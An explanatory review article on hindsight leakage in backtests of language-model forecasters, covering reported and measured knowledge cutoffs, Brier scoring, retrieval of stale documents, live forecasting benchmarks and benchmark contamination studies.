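# Hindsight leakage and knowledge cutoffs in testing language models on past events and changing facts

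## Knowledge cutoffs and why they distort tests on past events

Large language models are trained on text that ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Researchers, banks and governments want to know how well these models forecast elections, inflation or court rulings. The quickest way to test this is to ask about past events, because the answers are on record, but the training text may cover those events too. A model asked in 2026 to "predict" an inflation figure from 2023 may reproduce the published number, and its score then reflects memory more than foresight. This problem is usually called hindsight leakage, temporal leakage or lookahead bias.

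The end date of the training text also causes the opposite problem. Facts change after that date, so a model that relies on the text gives answers that were once correct but no longer are.

### How a model acquires facts, and where they stop

During training, a model guesses the next word of a passage, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the guess. The model keeps no copy of the passage, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. A fact exists in the model only as the combined effect of many small adjustments. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that the chance of recalling a fact depends on how often the training text stated it, and that the small updates fade unless later text reinforces them. The fact also has to appear in varied wordings, since repeating one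 sentence is not enough.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,048 statements about invented entities, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Because the facts were made up, they could control exactly how often the training text mentioned each one. They mixed in paraphrases at different rates, then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts. Accuracy was around chance with no mentions and rose roughly logarithmically as mentions increased, so early mentions added much more than later ones.

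A language model learns a lot about a national election, which thousands of articles report, but may learn nothing about a minor company's quarterly sales. Its training text also leaves out some of what was published before the cutoff. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes a search of the model's training text for web pages that helped answer factual benchmark questions. More than 60% of the pages were missing, because the developers had skipped the source or a filter had removed the page.

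A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which, according to its developer, its training data end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the company's current models. Published dates can mean different things, however. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page gives both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", defined as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Both fall in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. An evaluator who took February as the limit would treat five months of possibly familiar events as unknown to the model. A model's effective cutoff, the date at which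 its demonstrated knowledge of a subject ends, can differ from both dates, so reported cutoffs do not guarantee where a model's knowledge ends.

### Backtests and the dates that matter

The soundest way to test a forecaster is a live evaluation, which collects its answers before the events happen and scores them afterwards. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can take months or years. Models do not stay at the front of the field that long. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by November its overview of current models led with Claude Fable 5.2.

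Evaluators therefore use backtests, a method long used in finance. They pick a past date, ask the model about events that have resolved since, and require it to answer as if it were that date. They can score the answers the same day. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason to test over long past periods in finance. Market conditions change and economic outcomes are noisy, so the few months after a recent model's cutoff may not be enough to tell skill from luck.

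Three dates determine whether a backtest question is safe from hindsight leakage. The as-of date is the past date from which the forecaster is supposed to predict, using no later information. The resolution date is when the answer becomes known. The third date is the model's knowledge cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the question of whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. Suppose that the as-of date is 1 January 2023 and that official statistics settle the answer on 31 January 2024. Thirteen months of news separate these dates, and the risk of leakage depends on where the model's cutoff falls relative to them.

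| Model's cutoff | Training text from after the as-of date | Exposure of the question |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2022 | None | None through training |
| End of June 2023 | Six months of economic news, without the outcome | The model cannot recall the answer, but holds later evidence about it |
| End of June 2024 | Eighteen months, including five months after the outcome was known | The model may recall the answer |

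Zhang and Stadie count a question as clean if it resolves after the model's cutoff, and the model with the June 2023 cutoff meets this rule. The rule keeps the outcome out of the training data, but under a strict as-of date, the model should not know anything published after that date either. A forecaster on 1 January 2023 had not seen that spring's unemployment figures, and this model may have. An evaluator can avoid this problem by moving the as-of date forward to the cutoff.

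A fixed list of forbidden facts cannot replace the dates because, as *TEMPO* (2026) observes, the same fact may be legitimate for one question and a violation for another. For example, an inflation figure published in April 2023 is hindsight if the as-of date is January 2023, but ordinary background if the as-of date is June 2023.

### Three routes for hindsight

Training leakage reaches the model through its parameters. It is easy to confuse with ordinary data contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training text, but it can occur even if the questions have never appeared anywhere. Zhang and Stadie describe the mechanism as a common cause, because the events of 2023 both determined the answer to the recession question and led to the articles on which the model later trained. Deleting the benchmark from the training text would therefore do very little to prevent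 this leakage.

Models can retain a lot about past events. Qian and colleagues built a benchmark of dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. One question asked for the inflation rate for June 2023 and offered 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4% as choices. They excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" earned no credit beyond chance. On the remaining questions, chance accuracy was about 27%, and GPT-5, which has a reported cutoff of September 2024, scored 76%.

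Retrieval leakage comes through documents that a person or search tool supplies with the question. Restricting a search to pages dated before the as-of date does not fully prevent it. Paleka and colleagues note that websites revise pages without changing the publication date, and an old article can appear beside a sidebar of current headlines.

Logical leakage occurs when the choice or wording of a question gives away the answer, even to a model with no memory of the event and no documents about it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can grade a prediction in 2035 only if the matter is already settled. A "no" could not be confirmed until 2040, so the answer must be "yes".

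### What a leaked answer does to the score

Most forecasting tests report the Brier score. If p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score for that question is (p − y)². The test averages this over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

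Without hindsight, a model might score 0.20 on each of ten questions, a modest result equivalent to putting about 55% on the outcome that occurs. If it recalls three of the outcomes exactly and gives them a probability of 1 or 0, those three questions score zero, the other seven still score 0.20, and the average is 1.40 ÷ 10 = 0.14. The score has improved by 30%, but the model forecasts no better than before. If human forecasters averaged 0.17 on the same ten questions, the leak would move the model from a worse score than theirs to a better one.

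Recalling an answer improves a model's score more when the question was more uncertain. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, the frequency of such events, can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for an even coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so knowing the outcome in advance improves the score on average about five times as much on the coin toss. For the same reason, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. One common fix is to subtract the model's score from that of a crowd forecast, the probability that human forecasters or a prediction market gave at a stated time, to adjust for how hard the questions are.

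### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie separate three things that are combined in even a score against the crowd. The test is meant to measure skill, which is the ability to reason from what was known to what was likely. Leakage is outcome information that the model should not have. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on events close to its cutoff, because it knows more about the period just before them.

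A model can legitimately forecast events soon after its training cutoff better than later ones, though the difference can look like cheating on a chart. A model whose training ended in June 2023 has training data on who was in office that summer, which bills were pending and what prices had been doing. It should therefore forecast August 2023 better than August 2025, just as a newspaper reader forecasts next month better than the year after next. None of that information comes from after the as-of date, provided the as-of date is no earlier than the cutoff.

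Recency and leakage both depend on an event's distance from the cutoff, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers often compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models where it should have found no leakage, because every question resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. Four of the five still did markedly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd.

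The 0.14 in the example above could come from a model that would have scored 0.20 had it not remembered three outcomes, from one that was well informed about the months in question, or from one that is good at forecasting. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Hindsight in people

Psychologists had studied the same problem in people for decades before language models existed. In the founding experiments, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave subjects a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some subjects read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, and for most of these groups the report was false. All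 then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. English-speaking subjects gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8% without a report and 57.2% when told it had happened. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told subjects to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, subjects had to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points.

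Later evidence is more mixed. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failed ones. In one of the failed replications, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

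Fischhoff's subjects differ from language models in two ways. They misjudged what they would have predicted, usually by about ten points, and only about 2% of those who received an outcome rated it as certain. A model in a backtest may know the answer and give it in place of a forecast, which takes a question's Brier score from 0.20 to zero. Fischhoff also knew which subjects had received which outcome in 1975, because he had handed out the booklets, whereas an evaluator has no list of the outcomes a model has seen.

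### The opposite fault: knowledge that is out of date

Outside a backtest, the same cutoff leaves a model with too little information. If a company changed its chief executive in September 2026, a model whose training ended that June will tend to name the predecessor when asked in December who leads the company.

The usual remedy is to let the model look things up. AliceAI's developers, for example, want the model to carry broad knowledge in its parameters and use search for rare or recent facts. The general design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system keeps a collection of documents, normally split into passages. For each question, a retriever picks the passages that best match it, a re-ranker orders them by apparent usefulness, and the language model writes an answer with the top few in its prompt.

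This only partly solves the problem, because documents go out of date too. A stale document was correct when written but no longer is at the time of the question. For example, a shop's page may still list a 30-day refund period after the shop has cut it to 14 days. The old page may match a customer's question word for word, and nothing in its text shows that it is out of date. In a backtest set before the change, however, the 30-day page is the right one to supply, and the current page would leak later information.

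## Finding out where a model's knowledge ends

Before running a backtest, an evaluator has to decide which date to treat as the end of the model's knowledge. The cutoff that the developer reports does not guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. As Paleka and colleagues point out, developers publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. Anthropic, for example, lists a date for each model on its help page and warns users that the model may not know about anything later.

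A reported cutoff date that is a little too early does users no harm, because the model knows more than they expect. It does harm evaluators, because their test may include events the model already knows.

### Reported cutoffs and release dates

The release date also matters, because a finished model cannot have learned about later events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives both the cutoff and the release date for that model, and Anthropic also publishes both for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI publishes the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the launch, which at first covered only selected customers. The cutoffs of the two Google models below come from Google's *Gemini models* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Their release dates are the dates of their model cards (documents describing each model), as listed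 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Gap, from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Over 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Just over 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Just over 4 months |

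Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 fit that trend, but the gap also depends on the developer. The three models released in early September 2026 have cutoffs up to three months apart. Models released at different times can also share a cutoff, as Claude Fable 5.1 and the later Fable 5.2 do.

### Why a model's knowledge does not match the date

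Old web pages and repeated copies can make a model's knowledge older than its reported cutoff. Later training and system prompts can add facts from after the cutoff.

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 also contains pages that nobody has updated for years. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of several open models for copies of Wikipedia articles and worked out which month's version each copy matched best. Snapshots from 2023 contained versions going back to 2016. The developers of one model, RedPajama, had added a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data predated 2023.

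Removing duplicates should reduce this problem, but the usual filters miss many copies. The filter for C4, a widely used web dataset, discarded repeats of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues still found two documents in it that differed only in spacing. RefinedWeb, another dataset, excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

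Removing duplicates successfully can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a 2020 dataset, includes the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. Pythia models trained on the Pile match that version distinctly better than others. When the developers trained Pythia on the Pile without duplicates, the best match moved back towards the older pages in the web data.

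A model can learn newer facts after its main training run, called pre-training. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a reported cutoff may cover only the pre-training data, so ratings collected later could leak a small amount about the months after the cutoff, but they do not measure this effect. Google (2026), in its summary of the data behind Gemini 3 Pro, gives the cutoff as January 2025 and adds that it may periodically update its models afterwards.

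A system prompt, the instructions an application gives the model before the user's first message, can also contain recent facts. Claude's consumer app once ran on a model with a cutoff of November 2024. According to a leaked copy that Paleka and colleagues cite, its system prompt stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. A backtest run through that app would have given the model the outcome of any question about the inauguration. Anthropic publishes its apps' system prompts, so evaluators can check them, or test through the programming interface with their own prompt.

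System prompts can also affect the result by changing which questions a model will answer. Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. They asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and the model replied that it had no public record of a meeting. When they asked again with a system prompt stating that the model's cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November 2023 in San Francisco.

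The model's correct answer looks like knowledge from beyond its official cutoff, since the two governments announced the meeting only on 8 November, but Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm this. Newspapers were already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have guessed 15 November as the most likely date. Asking about many November events that nobody could have foreseen would be a stronger test than this one answer. The example does show that a model's refusal to answer is weak evidence that it does not know, because changing one sentence in the prompt turned the refusal into a correct answer.

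### Measuring with successive versions of a page

Evaluators can also measure the cutoff themselves. Cheng and colleagues rely on the fact that a model predicts text better if it resembles what the model saw in training. They measure this with perplexity. If a passage has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

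A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Lower values mean the text is more familiar to the model.

Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, which mostly came from oddities such as a page that had briefly become a redirect, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's wording best.

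Three families of models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For RedPajama, the lowest point was in mid-2019, nearly four years before the date of its newest Wikipedia copy. The difference arose because perplexity was lowest around the months from which Cheng and colleagues had found the most copies in the training data. With 100 articles, the method gave the same dates as with the full set, and the curves became erratic only at 50. Small and large models from the same family had their lowest perplexity in the same month.

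For sources that publish new items instead of revising old ones, the evaluator looks for a rise in perplexity. Cheng and colleagues ran the same models on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web training data ended.

RedPajama's effective cutoff of 2019 is easy to misuse in a backtest. It is the date of the Wikipedia version that the model matches best, but the training data also included the March 2023 version. A test on events from 2021 would therefore cover things that were in the training data. The effective cutoff is more useful for anticipating outdated answers, because the model will often give a 2019 answer where users expect a 2023 one. Measuring it requires the probability that the model gave to each token, so *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as limited to open models.

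### Measuring with questions about dated events

Pęzik and colleagues designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by story. A language model then drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered before the news broke. A typical question is on what date the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

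Each model answers all the questions, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it does not know the answer. A second language model compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83.

Pęzik and colleagues then order the scores by event date and look for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT, which splits the series into segments, each with its own average. Adding a break brings the scores closer to their segment's average but also adds a fixed penalty, so the algorithm keeps a break only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. The number of breaks doesn't have to be set in advance.

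The clearest case is xAI's Grok-4. Its answers averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 on events from 2021 until late 2024. PELT placed breaks on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and over the same period the share of questions Grok-4 declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. This fits xAI's reported cutoff of November 2024. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

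Other models show less agreement between the developer's date, the model's own answer and the breaks that Pęzik and colleagues measured.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
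| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it first on data up to early 2023 and then on a smaller amount of later material. But at least twelve of the models they tested, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same month. The questions may become harder from that point, or the companies may share a source of web text that has less material from then on. A break shared by many unrelated models is therefore poor evidence about any one of them.

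The last break is more informative, but it marks where a model's knowledge becomes sparse, and the model may still know about some later events. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still averaged 0.19 points after its break in September 2023. Some of that will be luck, because a few questions have only two plausible answers, and the grading model sometimes gives full marks to a plausible wrong answer. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model closely and found that it got full marks on 20 of 252 questions after the cutoff, which they attributed to guesses and grading errors. Knowledge of events up to July 2024, the cutoff OpenAI reports, would also keep the average above zero.

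Refusals make it harder to tell where a model's knowledge ends. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions after October 2023, so its row in the table would look the same whether it knew nothing about November or had learned in post-training to decline such questions. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately for this reason, but readers can't tell from the count why the model refused.

A model can also retain information that a test fails to detect. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of a maths test and a coding test to the early part of a long training run. By the end of the run, the models scored about the same as models that had never seen the tests. Ordinary post-training, with no test questions in it, then brought back an advantage, usually of more than two percentage points. These were small models, and the leaked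 material was test problems instead of news, so the effect may differ in size for larger models or knowledge of events. The result is still a reason to test the finished model, because testing at an earlier stage of training may miss knowledge that surfaces later.

### Why asking the model works badly

A model has no record of its own training. It generates a date like any other text, from patterns in its training data and whatever its developer has trained or prompted it to output. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 is also the cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Web pages about early versions of ChatGPT often mention that date, so GPT-OSS-120B may well have learned it from such pages.

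The month before a cutoff is also underrepresented in training data, because people keep writing about events for years. The text a model could use to infer its own cutoff is therefore mostly about earlier periods, which probably makes its estimate too early. The error can also go the other way. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, gave its cutoff as October 2023, but its accuracy dropped in January 2023.

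Evaluators can also accidentally change the cutoff a model reports. When Paleka and colleagues wrote a November 2023 cutoff into GPT-4o's system prompt, the model described its last update as November 2023. An evaluator who mentions a date in the prompt and then asks for the cutoff may only get the same date back.

### Different cutoffs for different subjects

A model's knowledge can end at different dates in different domains. Google DeepMind reports a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop 14 months earlier, at January 2025, the cutoff of the Gemini 3 family. It does not list the domains, so an evaluator testing the model on shipping disruptions, for example, cannot tell which date applies.

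Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a 2023 cutoff, but the model knows the 2022 version of the tax code best. Models also learn widely reported events better than obscure ones, so a cutoff measured on obscure events will look too early for a backtest on famous ones. It is safest to measure the cutoff with the kind of events that the test will use. About 100 documents per month were enough for the Wikipedia method.

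### Choosing the date for a backtest

To handle the uncertainty, Paleka and colleagues suggest either adding a buffer of a few months to the reported cutoff or using only events from after the release date. The release date is a strict limit on the training data of any model whose parameters do not change afterwards, which is true of open models and of most models sold under a fixed version name.

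The better choice depends on the gap between the two dates. For Gemini 3 Pro, a three-month buffer ends on 30 April 2025, and waiting for the release date would lose more than six months of questions. For GPT-6 Astra, the buffer ends on 30 July 2026, only five weeks before the release date, so using the riskier buffer gains little. For Claude Fable 5.1, the buffer would run to the end of September, a month past the release, so the release date is both earlier and safer.

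Evaluators who use a buffer should start it from the end of the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data run five months past its reliable cutoff, so a three-month buffer added to that cutoff would end within the training period. The right length for the buffer is also uncertain. The suggestion of a few months rests mainly on the GPT-4o example, which may have been a lucky guess by the model. Where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, evaluators should use only events after the model's release date, even though this leaves fewer questions.

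The release date also works when the developer reports no cutoff, as with some of Mistral's models. It fails if the model changes without a new name, or if the name starts to point to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so anyone who continued a backtest under the old name after that day was testing a newer model. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version, the system prompt and the dates of their runs.

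The cutoff date an evaluator picks is also the earliest safe as-of date, and an error in it weakens later checks that compare scores before and after the cutoff. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a known date. With other models, a later cutoff leaves fewer test questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a short window after the cutoff also limits tests to short-term forecasts, which may be weak evidence of a model's skill at longer ones. They add that backtesting may become impossible if companies begin to update their models continuously.

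## Using questions about events after the cutoff

Once an evaluator has a cutoff date for a model, the safest test uses only questions whose answers did not exist on that date. The evaluator can run a live evaluation or use a set of dated questions that its makers keep extending, scoring each model only on questions dated after its cutoff. Dated sets give results the same day, but they depend on the dates being right and the content being new.

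### Live evaluation

ForecastBench is a large live test of forecasting. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Dataset questions come from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. For example, a program can take a share price and ask whether it will be higher on a given date. ForecastBench adds new questions and outcomes every night, and forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the answers. It then compares the Brier scores of models with those of people, including superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

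FutureX applies the same idea to agents, models that can search and use other tools. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *OKBench* that FutureX covers 500 events and automatically adds new ones daily and weekly. They also point out that no forecasting test can show whether a system finds the right document, because no document contains the answer to a question about the future.

Expert forecasters clearly outperformed the best model in ForecastBench's first comparison, which used 200 questions. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that models would close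 it in November.

They seem to have closed it sooner. The latest results, from July 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the entry from the company Cassi AI was 0.41, meaning two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap this large 41% of the time by chance. The values for xAI's two entries were 0.16 and 0.15. The institute reads the results as parity and warns that they may shift as more questions resolve.

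The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore compares the two using difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, which correct for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this adjustment becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute also saw a need for new human forecasts and planned another round for autumn 2026.

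Dominus (2026) describes a different problem in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so they can repeat it. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's judgement more than the model's.

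People still outperform models in other live tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The bots scored lower in all four, and only the second gap was small enough to be chance. The review also cautions against trusting published claims of parity based on backtests, because many of those studies acknowledge problems with leaked information.

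### Sets that add new questions

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests on sites such as LeetCode, records their release dates and scores a model's code by running it against tests. An evaluator can limit a test to problems released after the model's cutoff. This works only while the set keeps growing. When Li and colleagues reviewed it in 2025, the public releases stopped at 1 June 2024, before the reported cutoff of every current model in the previous section's table of release dates.

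*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. It finds them in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with a start date. For example, one record lists Lionel Messi as a member of Paris Saint-Germain, and a later one lists Inter Miami instead. For each change, a program writes a question from a template and attaches a Wikipedia article revised after the change. The model either answers in its own words, which the program compares with the accepted names, or chooses between the new answer, the old answer, an unrelated one and "Unknown". Annotators judged about 97% of the benchmark's answers to basic questions correct.

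A change can be announced before it takes effect. Companies often name a new chief executive months before the person takes over. If evaluators choose questions only by the date a fact became true, the model could already have read about the change, so they should also check when it was announced.

Li and colleagues built OKBench to produce a new set of questions whenever someone needs one. Their program collects the past day's articles from about thirty news outlets, and GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions per article. A second pass discards questions that are ambiguous or refer to "the article". A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21. Each set gets a signature that records the model, its settings, the time and a random code, so other evaluators can tell which questions a score refers to.

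Medical questions rarely have one-word answers, so *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores answers against weighted criteria. It collects cases every week from four online medical communities and keeps only those with a reply from a verified physician. Language models rewrite each discussion as a case and discard it if the physician's advice contradicts published medical evidence. Another model turns the advice into a list of criteria with weights from −10 to 10. The score is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights, with negative results counted as zero. For example, if a case has positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 and a penalty of −8 for unsafe advice, an answer that meets the first and third but triggers the penalty scores (10 + 4 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.3.

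### Why fixed sets decay

A question set that its makers never extend becomes less useful with each new model, because developers may train on the set itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested this on four public base models, which have been through pre-training only. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out the test's next questions with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem.

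The study counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its answer options (if it had any) and the reference answer. It allowed differences in capitalization and spacing but not paraphrases. Results across 20 benchmarks varied widely between models.

| Base model | HumanEval (coding) items leaked | OpenBookQA (science) items leaked | GSM8K (maths) items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
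|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when the researchers mark every leaked item wrong. This rule assumes that the model could not have solved any of these items without having seen them, so the adjusted score is best read as a lower limit. On GSM8K, the rule cuts ERNIE's score from 91.21 to 17.21, but only 19.9% of the problems can still count as correct. The model therefore solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced and about 92% of those it had. If the problems it had not reproduced were new to it, recall added only about six percentage points on the leaked ones. But the model may have trained on the other problems without being able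 to recite them, in which case the 86% is inflated.

Keeping part of a test private does not always protect it. The same study examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades agents with tests they cannot see. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules from the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

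Forecasting questions can leak in the same way. Once a benchmark publishes its resolved questions, later models can train on the answers, so each batch is free of leakage only for models whose training ended before the events it covers.

### How rankings change without exposed questions

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on Manifold questions that had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The latest model cutoff was August 2025. Of the 208 questions in the main set, 48 resolved after 1 September 2025. Douven added 46 more from the same period to make a clean set of 94 questions, all resolved after every model's cutoff.

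The Spearman rank correlation between the models' order on the full set and their order on the clean set was 0.532. This measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models, where d is the number of places that each one moves, it equals

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

With 15 models, a value of 0.532 means that a typical model moved about four places. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 9th, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 14th to 6th.

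Some of this movement is probably noise. A forecaster who gave random probabilities would average a Brier score of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions. The models scored between 0.27 and 0.41 on the full set, so their scores probably vary about as much from question to question. An average over 94 questions would then have a standard error of about 0.03, while neighbouring models on the full set were only about 0.01 apart. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models answered the same questions and made some of the same mistakes. Even so, a ranking of 15 close competitors would shift between any two sets of this size, and Douven says that 94 questions are too few for a stable one. To test how easily noise could produce this much movement, one could draw many random sets of 94 from the full 208, rank the models on each and see how often the correlation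 with the full ranking falls as low as 0.53.

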